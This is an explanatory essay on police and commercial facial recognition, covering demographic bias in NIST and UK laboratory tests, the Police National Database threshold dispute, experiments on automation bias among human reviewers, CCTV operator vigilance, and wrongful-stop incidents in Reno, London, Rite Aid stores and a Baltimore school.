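An average false-alarm rate can hide very large differences between groups, as the last two columns of the table show. When the person was not in the database, the Cognitec algorithm at a threshold of 0.80 still returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women.

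When the software wrongly lists people from the gallery, the mistake harms them and not the person in the probe image, who may even benefit if police pursue someone else. The people wrongly listed mostly belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe, so a search for an unknown Black woman puts other Black women at risk of becoming suspects.

Better photographs wouldn't remove these differences, because NIST finds them even with high-quality, visa-style probes and attributes them to how developers train their algorithms. In one highlighted result, the false-alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. NIST's gallery held over three times as many East Asian women, but the extra chances for error explain only a small part of the gap. In another highlighted result, the rate for West African women was 19 times the rate for Eastern European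 women, although the gallery held less than half as many West African women. NIST also points to a result where the rate was never more than three times that for Eastern European women, so large gaps are avoidable, and police can ask about them when they choose a product.

NIST recommends setting the threshold to limit false alarms for the worst-affected group. For the Cognitec algorithm, that would mean a threshold of at least 0.85, or 0.90 if police want no false alarms on photographs like these. Raising the threshold also makes the algorithm miss more matches, and the miss rate differs by group. At 0.90, the algorithm found 98% of the Asian people who were in the gallery, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

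Each group's share of the wrong candidates also depends on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of probes from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the probes to match arrest numbers, using the same algorithm, Black women fell to 9% and white men rose to 29%. A search for a Black woman was still more likely to put a wrong person at the top of the list than a search for a white man, but searches for Black women were now a much smaller share of the total.

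### The Police National Database threshold

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They treat the results as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator checks the candidates by eye, then an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms. Both are supposed to look for corroboration before anyone acts.

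In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, Jones (2026) says that the National Physical Laboratory shared its first findings of possible bias with the Home Office in March 2024, and that ministers learned of them that October. Drawing on police chiefs' documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

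At 25,000 searches a month, the difference between 56% and 14% is about 10,500 searches. Forces saw this as a loss of leads, and the documents describe a "once effective tactic" that now gave "results of limited benefit". But in the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false alarm and lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same was true of real searches, most of the leads lost at the higher threshold would have been false. But if CCTV images lower the scores of correct matches, the higher threshold may have removed many real offenders from the results.

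The published figures don't show how often the search helped. The 56% measures only how often it produced a name. To learn more, police could have taken a few hundred searches that lost their candidates and checked how many of those candidates later turned out to be the right person.

The police chiefs' lead for the database defended the reversal in remarks quoted by DESIblitz, saying that the decision was "not taken lightly", that it protected the public from dangerous people, and that the council had reissued training and guidance so that users would apply the existing safeguards. This is a reasonable argument if the human checks catch the false candidates, but the laboratory acknowledges that it didn't test whether they do. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether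 the tool is useful only if its users accept the bias.

As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. That is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes. Nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office does say that when a person is in the gallery, the search finds them more than 99% of the time at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the search reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that police were still working in the range where the differences between groups are large.

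Upgrading the software was another option besides changing the threshold. The database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its later versions were more accurate and much less biased, but the laboratory tested only version 5.5.

The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, had heard about the bias only the week before, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). By then the Home Office had bought the Idemia algorithm as a replacement, with operational testing due in early 2026. It had also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches.

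### If the algorithm is nearly perfect

Defenders of face search can fairly object that all this describes an old product. On the same photographs, the Idemia algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, it also returned no match when the person was absent, so there was no difference between demographic groups.

Accuracy like that greatly reduces the number of false candidates. If the false match rate were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of false candidates in the illustration's larger gallery of 2.5 million faces would fall from 25 to 0.025, and about 95% of reported candidates would be right. With a sharp photograph and a strict threshold, a match from a very good algorithm is a strong lead, much stronger than a match on a red top and blue jeans.

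But the perfect result came from the same sharp photographs and the same gallery of 180,000. The laboratory ran about 3,900 searches for people who weren't in the gallery and got no false alarms. Even if those searches were fully independent, which they weren't quite because 401 people supplied all the probes, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,300. If false alarms grew in proportion to the gallery, that upper limit would become roughly 1 in 12 for a database of 19 million images. The real rate may be far lower, but this test can't establish that.

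Even a better algorithm can't find someone who isn't in the gallery. Without a score threshold, it will still return a full list of wrong people. Because it judges likeness better, those people may look more like the offender, which could make them harder for an operator to reject.

Police will still have to choose the threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) on the Idemia algorithm says laboratory and other evidence will guide the recommended settings. It also lets police consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If the new threshold returns too few names from blurred CCTV stills, forces will have the same reason they had in 2024 to ask for a lower one.

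## How people judge the candidates a machine picks

When British police chiefs went back to a lower threshold on the Police National Database, they relied on people to reject the extra wrong faces by eye.

People are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces even without software. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs on ID cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and in a second test they did no better than students. A face search makes the reviewer's job even harder because it picks out faces that resemble the one being searched for.

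### Why look-alikes fill the list

Most strangers are easy to tell apart because they differ in age, sex or face shape. A face search removes the people who are easy to rule out. If it returns eight candidates from a gallery of a million, it has discarded the 999,992 faces it scored as less similar to the probe image, so any wrong person left on the list is there because he resembles the offender.

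People and software judge likeness somewhat differently, but their judgments probably overlap. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, suggest that similar facial features may mislead both, which would make some of the software's errors hard for a person to detect.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on real candidate lists. The lists came from software made by Cognitec, whose later algorithm searched the Police National Database. The software compared a passport applicant's photograph with more than a million others and returned the eight most similar. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older picture of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say the applicant wasn't there.

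In the first experiment, 36 students could take as long as they liked over each list. With adult faces they were right 45% of the time. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on half the lists. (That person would also never have caught a fraud, so the comparison is a little unfair to the students.)

Ageing made the task harder, since the two pictures of an adult applicant were nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing can explain only why people failed to recognise applicants who were on the list, and the students did about as badly when the applicant was absent from it. White and colleagues infer that the software's choices were easier to mistake for the applicant than the faces researchers had picked by hand for earlier tests. In one of those tests, by Bruce and colleagues in 1999, people compared a face with ten others and made errors 30% of the time.

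A side result from White and colleagues' second experiment is consistent with this. People usually find faces of another ethnicity harder to match, but here they did slightly better on non-Caucasian applicants (52%) than on Caucasian ones (48%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more faces to search for Caucasian look-alikes. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and offer the explanation only as a possibility. If it is right, a larger police gallery produces more false candidates, and more convincing ones.

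The software in that study put the right person in its top eight about 90% of the time in a test on 1.6 million police photographs. Current algorithms do much better, but their greater accuracy doesn't make the wrong faces on a list any easier to reject.

### What practice and expertise add

White and colleagues' second experiment gave three groups 18 seconds to judge each list. The 48 untrained people were right 47.6% of the time. The 24 passport officers scored 48.1%, although they had reviewed such lists at work for eight years on average, and staff in that job check about 60 a day. The seven specialist facial examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, scored 69.1%.

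Length of service made no detectable difference among the passport staff. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so accuracy depends heavily on who does the checking. The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else. They seem to be skilled at seeing differences between similar faces, which a police force needs to avoid picking the wrong person. With only seven examiners, though, the study couldn't show whether this skill came from training, feedback or natural ability.

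Practice may fail to help because reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) makes this point about experience in general. It seems especially true of police work, where an operator who wrongly rejects a candidate may never find out. The paper also cites a US government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Results for untrained people may therefore be closer to ordinary police practice than results for examiners.

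### Three innocent men and a score of 98

A reviewer usually sees other information beside a face, and Stewart and Kukucka tested whether it changes how people judge the face. They recruited 149 American adults online, none of whom were professional face examiners.

In one task, participants saw a surveillance picture of an armed robber and three candidates that face recognition had supposedly found. The researchers had found the candidates through reverse image searches, and all three men were presumably innocent. A mock screen showed "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned to the men at random.

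| Score shown | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of picks among the 110 people who chose someone |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants thought a man looked more like the robber when he had a higher score. But the score made no difference to whom they identified: 38, 35 and 37 people picked the three men. So the experiment is evidence that a score can affect how similar two faces seem, but it doesn't show that people choose whoever has the top score. A sample of 110 could have missed a modest effect, since the true share of people who would choose the man with a score of 98 could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 43%.

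The candidate with the score of 98 always came first and the one with 84 always came last, so the ratings may have fallen because of the order and not the scores. Real lists are usually ordered this way too.

In the other task, all the faces were of Black men, and short biographies replaced the scores. The biographies were assigned to the candidates at random. One said the man had convictions for similar crimes, one said he had been in prison when the robbery happened, and one said he had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% the man who had been in prison and 23% the man who had served in the Coast Guard. The biographies had a large effect on identifications but only a small effect on similarity ratings.

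Previous convictions may be a reason to look into someone, but they can't show that two pictures are of the same face. An investigator who lets a criminal record influence the face comparison, and then also cites it as evidence against the person, has counted the record twice.

Oddly, 22 people identified the prisoner, who, according to the screen, couldn't have been there. Many participants apparently weren't reading closely. At the end, the researchers asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, and only 21 of the 149 participants made at most one mistake. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude everyone else, but kept them when they saw how many had failed. They argue that inattention usually weakens effects like these, so the real ones may be larger. They may be right, but the failed checks also make it hard to say what a reviewer who had read the file would do.

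It is also unclear from the study why biographies affected identifications when scores didn't. People may be influenced more by a story than by a number, or the mostly White participants may have found the Black faces harder to compare and so relied more on the text.

"None of them" was always an option and always the right answer, but 74% of participants identified an innocent man in the first task and 57% did in the second. The candidates weren't very good look-alikes. Only one face in the study got an average similarity rating above the midpoint of the scale, and a search of millions of photographs would usually find closer matches.

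### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

Fingerprint examiners also work from ranked lists. A computer compares a print from a crime scene with a large collection and returns the most similar ones. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment by Dror and colleagues (2012), who ran such searches and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

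The list in that experiment changed identifications, and it misled professionals doing their usual work, whereas the scores had not swayed lay people choosing among three faces. The length of the list may be one reason for the difference. Someone working through a long list may tire or stop early, so the order affects which prints they examine carefully, while three faces on one page are easy to compare in full.

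Information from outside the list can influence examiners too. Dror and Charlton (2006) asked fingerprint examiners to re-examine prints they had judged before, and led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

### When the computer says "same person"

Some systems give a reviewer a verdict on a single pair of faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated this with labels that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In each of three experiments, 30 students each judged 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed two different people. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. The table shows how much accuracy fell when the label was wrong instead of right.

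| Instructions to students | Fall when both pictures showed one person | Fall when they showed two people |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Check carefully, because some labels are wrong | 18 points | 22 points |
| Check carefully, after two rounds without a wrong label | 25 points | 39 points |

The second row is closest to what police forces ask of a human in the loop. When false matches were labelled "same", students who were checking carefully rejected only 48% of them. When false matches were labelled "unresolved", they rejected 69%. Students who tried to ignore the labels did somewhat better on wrongly labelled pairs, but that difference could be due to chance.

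The 39-point fall is the most alarming figure for a wrongly suspected person, but it has the least evidence behind it. Each student saw just one pair of different people labelled "same" in the final round, so the accuracy for such pairs is based on 30 answers. Still, a long run of correct labels could plausibly make people less likely to question the next one.

Howard and colleagues found a smaller effect with a larger sample. They gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces and excluded 33 people who failed an easy test with celebrities. For each pair, half of the people who saw labels read "same person" and half read "different people", so the labels carried no information. Volunteers mistook two people for one 25% of the time with the label "same person", 17% with "different people", and 19% with no label.

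Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well someone can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones and how alike two faces must look before that person says "same". The labels had no detectable effect on people's ability to tell the pairs apart, but they shifted the threshold for saying "same". A "same" label lowers the reviewer's threshold, much as police can lower the software's.

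The labels had the same influence whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. The influence can also grow when the pictures are harder to compare, as Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found with partly masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. Investigators face much the same problem when a robber wears a scarf over his mouth.

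These figures give a rough estimate of how much a human check improves a list. In the earlier illustration of a face search, 1,000 searches produced about 450 right names and 2,500 wrong ones, so 15% were right. If reviewers treated each name as volunteers treated the pairs labelled "same", Howard and colleagues' figures imply that they would accept 72% of the right names and 25% of the wrong ones. About 34% of the accepted names would then be right. On Fysh and Bindemann's figures for careful checkers, reviewers would accept 85% of the right names and 52% of the wrong ones, and only about 23% of the accepted names would be right. Both results are better than 15%, but well below the 95% or so reached with a matching tattoo. Trained examiners would presumably do better than these volunteers, while closer look-alikes would make the task harder.

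### Do people improve on the software?

A person and an algorithm together could in theory do better than either alone, but only if the person corrected the algorithm's mistakes and otherwise deferred to it. But according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), the few studies of such teams suggest that they fall well short of this.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different", saw the software's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the software would be right 92.3% of the time.

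Participants were right on 65.3% of pairs when working alone and 78.9% with the software's help. They would have scored 92.3% by copying the software's answers. Hua and colleagues cite several earlier experiments with the same outcome. In one, participants fell short of 100% even when the software was always right.

Participants could barely tell which of the software's answers to trust, which helps to explain the shortfall. In the published counts, they switched to its answer 1,513 times when it was right and 138 times when it was wrong. The gap is so large mainly because the software was rarely wrong. By a rough calculation from the counts, participants who disagreed with the software switched about half the time when it was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong.

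About three-quarters of the final mistakes came from people who kept a wrong answer even though the software had given them the right one. In this experiment, relying too little on the software reduced accuracy more than relying on it too much. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and a police force might willingly lose some correct matches if its reviewers caught the false ones. The reviewers in this experiment weren't good at catching false matches.

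Even when a participant's first answer matched the software's, it was right only about 93% or 94% of the time, hardly better than the software alone. The figure would have been nearly 96% if their mistakes had been unrelated, but participants got fewer than half of the pairs the software got wrong right, even before they saw its verdict. The researchers had created the software's errors by reversing a real algorithm's answers on pairs where its score was close to the threshold. Real errors probably cluster there too, but the overlap in mistakes partly reflects the researchers' choice of pairs.

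Participants also couldn't look at the faces again once they had read the verdict. Police reviewers can, and a second look might help them catch errors. The software helped people most when they had only two seconds, but they weren't significantly more likely to accept its errors at that speed. The experiment included just two errors at each speed, so it could easily have missed a difference.

Combining separate judgements works better. Howard and colleagues point to gains that Phillips and colleagues demonstrated in 2018 by merging the judgements of people and algorithms. A person and an algorithm each rate how likely two faces are to match, without access to the other's rating, and a third party combines the ratings.

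Combining a person's rating with the software's is useful because ratings show how strong each judgment is. Suppose the person is right 65% of the time, the software is right 92% of the time, and both answer only yes or no. If their errors are independent, the software will be right in about 86% of their disagreements, so it is best to ignore the person. But if both give ratings, a firm "no" from the person can outweigh a weak "yes" from the software. The gain will be smaller where both mistake the same look-alikes for the target.

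### Radiologists and other experts

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

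Sánchez cautions against applying those figures to hospitals. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than products in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment does show that long experience reduces the effect of a wrong suggestion without removing it. In another study that Sánchez reviews, the same bad advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. This agrees with what Howard and colleagues found for faces.

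The best evidence in favour of AI assistance also comes from mammography. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support cut their reading workload by 44%. The trial took place in a working screening service, so its evidence that experts and software can work well together deserves more weight than a laboratory result.

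Sánchez suggests that AI helps with some tasks and not others because some of its outputs are easier to check, though nobody has tested this directly. If the software marks a spot on an image, a doctor can easily check it by looking there. If it offers a conclusion, checking may take as much reasoning as reaching the conclusion unaided. Number plates seem easy to check, because an officer can read the plate. Face candidates seem harder, because the reviewer has to repeat the comparison the software has just made and is often worse at it than the software.

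Experts might still resist bad advice better when they are doing their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, or gave experts a task unlike their own work. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did a task that matched their work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. (The review divides the nine studies into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten.) It covers data analysis in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how people judge faces.

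Ziadeh and Knoche think a lack of incentive explains much of the bias in such studies. That is a fair criticism of Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, an online survey that paid participants $2.65 and in which most failed the attention check. Detectives have more reason to be careful than those participants did.

But motivation can't be the whole explanation. Dror's fingerprint examiners and Dratsch's radiologists did tasks close to their daily work. Stewart and Kukucka also cite a 2019 study in which misleading information influenced experienced crime-scene investigators as much as it did students. A stake in the answer may make reviewers look harder, but it can't give them the ability to tell two very similar faces apart. The passport officers in White and colleagues' study knew the task well and still did no better than untrained people.

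### From faces to footage

In none of these experiments did people review surveillance video with an AI's help, so any lesson for video is an inference.

The selection effect probably carries over best, because it comes from ranking and not from anything special about faces. As with the nurse in the hospital example, a reviewer who notices a similar build and similar clothes has mostly repeated the software's comparison. A feature the search didn't use can be good evidence. This could be the face after a clothing search or, after a face search, the suspect's height, a limp or a bag that other witnesses described.

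The percentages from these studies are the findings that apply least well to video investigation. Participants mostly judged still pictures, often within seconds, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone. A video reviewer can replay a clip, watch how someone walks and follow them to a camera with a better view, but the footage may be much worse than a passport photograph. It's unclear which of these differences matters more.

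The mix of right and wrong candidates will also differ in real work. White and colleagues put the applicant on half of their lists. In real passport work, where perhaps one application in 400 is fraudulent, a reviewer would see very few true matches, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear. An operator who has rejected 50 wrong candidates in a row may be too quick to reject the next, who could be the offender. If the system is nearly always right, operators may instead accept its rare false match.

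The experiment with biographies is relevant to products that show more than pictures, such as Flock's OS Investigate, which includes arrest records. If reading about convictions affects police officers as it affected Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers, an officer who reads the arrest record before watching the clip will be more inclined to recognise the driver.

The two human checks on the Police National Database have a similar problem. The investigating officer looks only at matches that an operator has already confirmed, so the officer starts out knowing that a colleague decided they show the same person. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, a human's verdict influenced people's judgement as much as a computer's did. The officer's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from someone who didn't know the operator's decision.

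## Live alerts and the footage nobody reviews

In those experiments, a search always gave the reviewers a face to judge. But an operator watching live cameras must first notice that something is happening. People often miss it, which is the best argument for software that raises alerts.

### What operators notice without help

In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) asked 42 full-time CCTV operators to watch a 90-minute video and spot four types of behaviour. They then collected data from 31 novices. The footage came from asset protection in heavy industry, according to a companion paper, *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*. Participants detected 50% of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms.

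Barry Norton of Milestone Systems, which makes video-management software, cites roughly this figure as the 42 professionals' score. But Donald and colleagues report it after adding the novices, so it probably describes all 73 people. The professionals alone may have scored higher or lower.

The researchers were mainly looking for a *vigilance decrement*, a fall in the speed or likelihood of noticing events as a watch goes on. As a group, the 42 operators didn't show one. But when the researchers divided them by the kind of surveillance they did at work, the generalists got worse over the 90 minutes, as did the novices. The specialists held steady for an hour and then improved.

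Norton cites British government security advice that concentration can start to decline after 20 to 30 minutes. In *See no evil*, a review of research on operators' attention, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues mention declines in tasks as short as 10 or 12 minutes. Donald and colleagues' results suggest that no single time limit fits everyone.

Psychologists disagree about why attention falls. One theory is that concentrating tires people, so they become less able to detect events. Another is that they remain able but become less willing, and save their effort for something more rewarding. Motivation seems to explain the specialists' late improvement more easily than fatigue does. In the companion paper, engagement with the task also rose and fell, in patterns that differed from person to person.

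The experiment was easier than the job in one respect, because the video contained things to find. Hodgetts and colleagues describe a site where operators watched 11 cameras around the clock for three weeks and detected no incidents. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, as researchers have also shown with airport X-ray screening. Operators on quiet sites may therefore do worse than the 50% figure, though an empty loading bay at night is also easier to watch than a busy plant.

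Operators in control rooms may have up to 50 screens in front of them, and one person may be responsible for as many as 175 cameras. In experiments, performance drops noticeably when people watch only four scenes at once. Some operators work four 12-hour day shifts, take two days off, and then work four 12-hour nights, although people are least efficient between about 1 and 7 in the morning. Colleagues' conversations and phone calls also distract operators. After a 20-second call, they have to work out what has changed on the screens.

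People concentrating on one thing can miss something else, even if it is conspicuous. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. Hodgetts and colleagues give the example of Fathers 4 Justice campaigners dressed as superheroes, who got past security at Buckingham Palace and other London landmarks.

People also choose badly where to look. Some employers tell operators only to "look out for incidents", and operators fall back on hunches. Studies have found that they often single out young men, especially those in hooded tops or baseball caps. An operator who follows a teenager in a hoodie on one screen may miss a theft on another. Experience helps, since trained operators scan scenes more efficiently and agree more about what looks suspicious, but they can agree and still be wrong.

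Recordings remove the time pressure, but some of these problems remain. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) warned that people are poor at noticing differences between recordings and usually overestimate how well they will do. They advised reviewers to check carefully that the same person appears in both recordings, and to work alone in a room without interruptions. That advice predates today's tracking software, but it applies directly to an operator checking whether the software has joined two people's routes into one.

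### Ignoring alerts and relying on them

Software could help with nearly all of this, since its performance doesn't decline over a night shift. Norton gives the example of a car that stops near a restricted entrance on three consecutive evenings. A guard who worked only one of those evenings would have no reason to notice the car, but software could flag the pattern.

Alerts only help if someone responds to them. Simple motion detectors go off for branches, animals and delivery vans. Operators who keep checking false alarms become slower to respond or stop responding, which the industry calls *alarm fatigue*.

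Suppose a site gets 50 alerts a day and has one real intrusion a month. An operator who dismissed all 1,500 of the month's alerts without looking would be right 99.9% of the time. Operators learn, accurately, that the next alert is almost certainly false, so ignoring alerts isn't simply laziness. If better software removed 94% of the false alarms, about 90 alerts a month would remain, which is a manageable number to check, but all but one would still be false.

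More reliable alerts create a different problem, because an operator who trusts them has less reason to watch the other screens. Hodgetts and colleagues discuss a model of attention in which people look more where they expect something to happen. After a football match, staff watching for fights may miss a pickpocket. A trusted alert system could have a similar effect by drawing attention to the screen with the alert, and operators could come to assume that nothing is happening when there is no alert.

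Relying on the software may still be sensible. If it catches 90% of incidents and an unaided operator catches 50%, the site is safer with the software even if the operator stops watching. If it catches only 30%, the operator should keep watching. Operators can learn little from experience about which situation they are in, because missed incidents rarely come to light.

### Experiments with operators and software

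No published experiment seems to have tested automation bias among operators reviewing CCTV with current AI. The closest is by Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, who simulated a system that helped people detect and track things on CCTV. They varied the information it gave about its own confidence, and measured how much people relied on it, how hard the work felt, and how well they did on a second task at the same time. (Someone who does better on the second task presumably has more attention to spare.)

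When the confidence information was reliable, people had a significantly lower workload and more spare mental capacity. This doesn't show that they caught more of the software's mistakes, and they might have had more spare capacity because they were checking less. The system was also a mock-up from more than a decade ago that couldn't write a fluent description of a clip or plan a search.

A good test wouldn't be very hard to build. Hodgetts and colleagues describe a simulated control room with six camera feeds, scripted incidents, messages from colleagues and eye-tracking equipment. Researchers could give half the participants an alert system designed to miss one incident in ten, and the other half no alerts. If the first group noticed those incidents less often than the second, the difference would measure how many omission errors the alerts caused. The same set-up could measure how often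 people accepted false alerts.

Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence about live alerts comes from incidents. These show how a human check can fail but not how often, because cases that go well seldom reach court or the news.

### An arrest at a Reno casino

In September 2023 a face-recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, alerted security staff to a possible match with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the property. Staff stopped Jason Killinger, a truck driver, as he was leaving, and called the police. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes how Richard Jager, a rookie officer, arrested him for trespassing on the basis of the match. The software had reportedly rated the match as 100% certain.

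Killinger was the wrong man. According to his lawsuit, as quoted in the AI Incident Database, the police held him for 11 hours, four of them in handcuffs, before a fingerprint check cleared him.

Jager had better evidence than the alert, because Killinger was carrying a Nevada driver's licence in his own name. It was a Real ID, which requires extra proof of identity. But Jager explained the licence away because it contradicted the match, suggesting that an employee at the state's licensing office might have conspired to supply it.

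A city prosecutor was later unable to confirm that Killinger was the person the casino's system had matched him with, and passed the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched police body-camera footage of the banned man receiving his trespass notice and saw that he and Killinger were different people. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy. According to court records described in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, her superiors ordered her not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

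Other parts of the case remain in dispute. Killinger alleges that Jager knowingly wrote false statements about his identity documents. The casino settled with Killinger for an undisclosed sum, and his lawyers have asked a federal judge to rule, without a jury trial, that the city is liable. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, support his lawsuit and argue that the city is liable because it didn't train officers to understand what a match means. An expert for Killinger says the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if he had been the banned man.

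In sworn statements, the casino's security director put the false positive rate of its alerts at around 10%, while a former security officer there said it was closer to 50% and a regular joke among staff. The former officer described getting up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, some for people who looked nothing alike. He also said guards were under constant pressure to make arrests.

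The guard's figure of up to a dozen false alerts a day is hard to reconcile with the director's estimate. If 12 false alerts were 10% of a day's total, there would have been 108 correct ones, which seems a lot of banned people for one casino, even if several cameras picked up the same person. If they were half the total, there would have been 12 correct ones. But "up to a dozen" describes the worst days, and the guard saw only his own shifts. The alert records would probably be more reliable than either man's memory.

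Both men may have underestimated how common false alerts are. Staff can easily recognise one when the two faces look nothing alike, but they are more likely to record a convincing look-alike as a correct match. On the night of the arrest, anyone keeping a tally would have counted Killinger as a correct match.

Even the lower figure is too high for anyone to act on an alert alone. Jager said he had made such arrests up to hundreds of times. If an officer made 200 arrests on unchecked alerts, 20 would be of the wrong person at the director's rate and 100 at the guard's. The real numbers could be much lower, since an identity check would normally catch some mistakes. The scores would have been little help. Dadashi and colleagues found that reliable confidence information helped, but a guard can learn almost nothing from a score of 100% that appears on a dozen false alerts a day.

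### Fewer false alerts in London

London's Metropolitan Police reported a much lower rate, about one in 200. In the force's September 2025 annual report, cited by Eurasia Review, live facial recognition produced 2,077 alerts, of which the force classified ten as false. Police approached six people after those false alerts and arrested none.

These figures suggest that live alerts can work well when the software is accurate and officers check what they are told. If each false alert involved one person, the people looking at the screens stopped four of the ten, and the other six led to a conversation with an officer on the street. Talking to someone who can prove who they are seems to have worked better than comparing pictures. But six cases are very few, and each time an innocent person still had to answer to the police. The force also classified the alerts itself, so it may have missed some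 false ones.

### One face in 130 stores

Shop workers have less time and training than police officers, and the person they stop may be a child. In a 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, alleged that staff had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false facial-recognition match. The system compared customers with images of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC said employees acting on the system's alerts had followed customers around shops, told them to leave or called the police.

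Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations and had stopped using the technology years earlier. It agreed to a settlement that barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. No court decided whether the FTC's account was right.

The complaint also described a failure that workers in a single store could not have noticed. In five days, the system allegedly produced more than 900 alerts for one watchlist image, in over 130 stores across the United States. That is about seven alerts per store, or one or two a day, which would have seemed plausible to a worker in any one of them. Anyone at head office who counted the alerts would have known that most were false, because one person can't visit that many stores across the country in five days.

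So asking each worker to look more carefully would have been an inefficient fix. If the FTC's account is correct, the company could have stopped hundreds of false alerts by removing one bad image. A human in the loop who sees one alert at a time can't recognise this kind of pattern, however conscientious they are.

### The gun alert that someone cancelled

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that looks for guns in camera footage raised an alert about a 16-year-old student sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He said he had been holding a bag of crisps. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon.

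People had reviewed the alert before the police came, according to the organisations involved. Omnilert, which makes the system, said its staff had looked at the image and sent it to the school district's safety team. The principal told families in a letter that the district's security department had cancelled the alert after confirming there was no weapon. But she had reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. News reports said she hadn't realised it had been cancelled.

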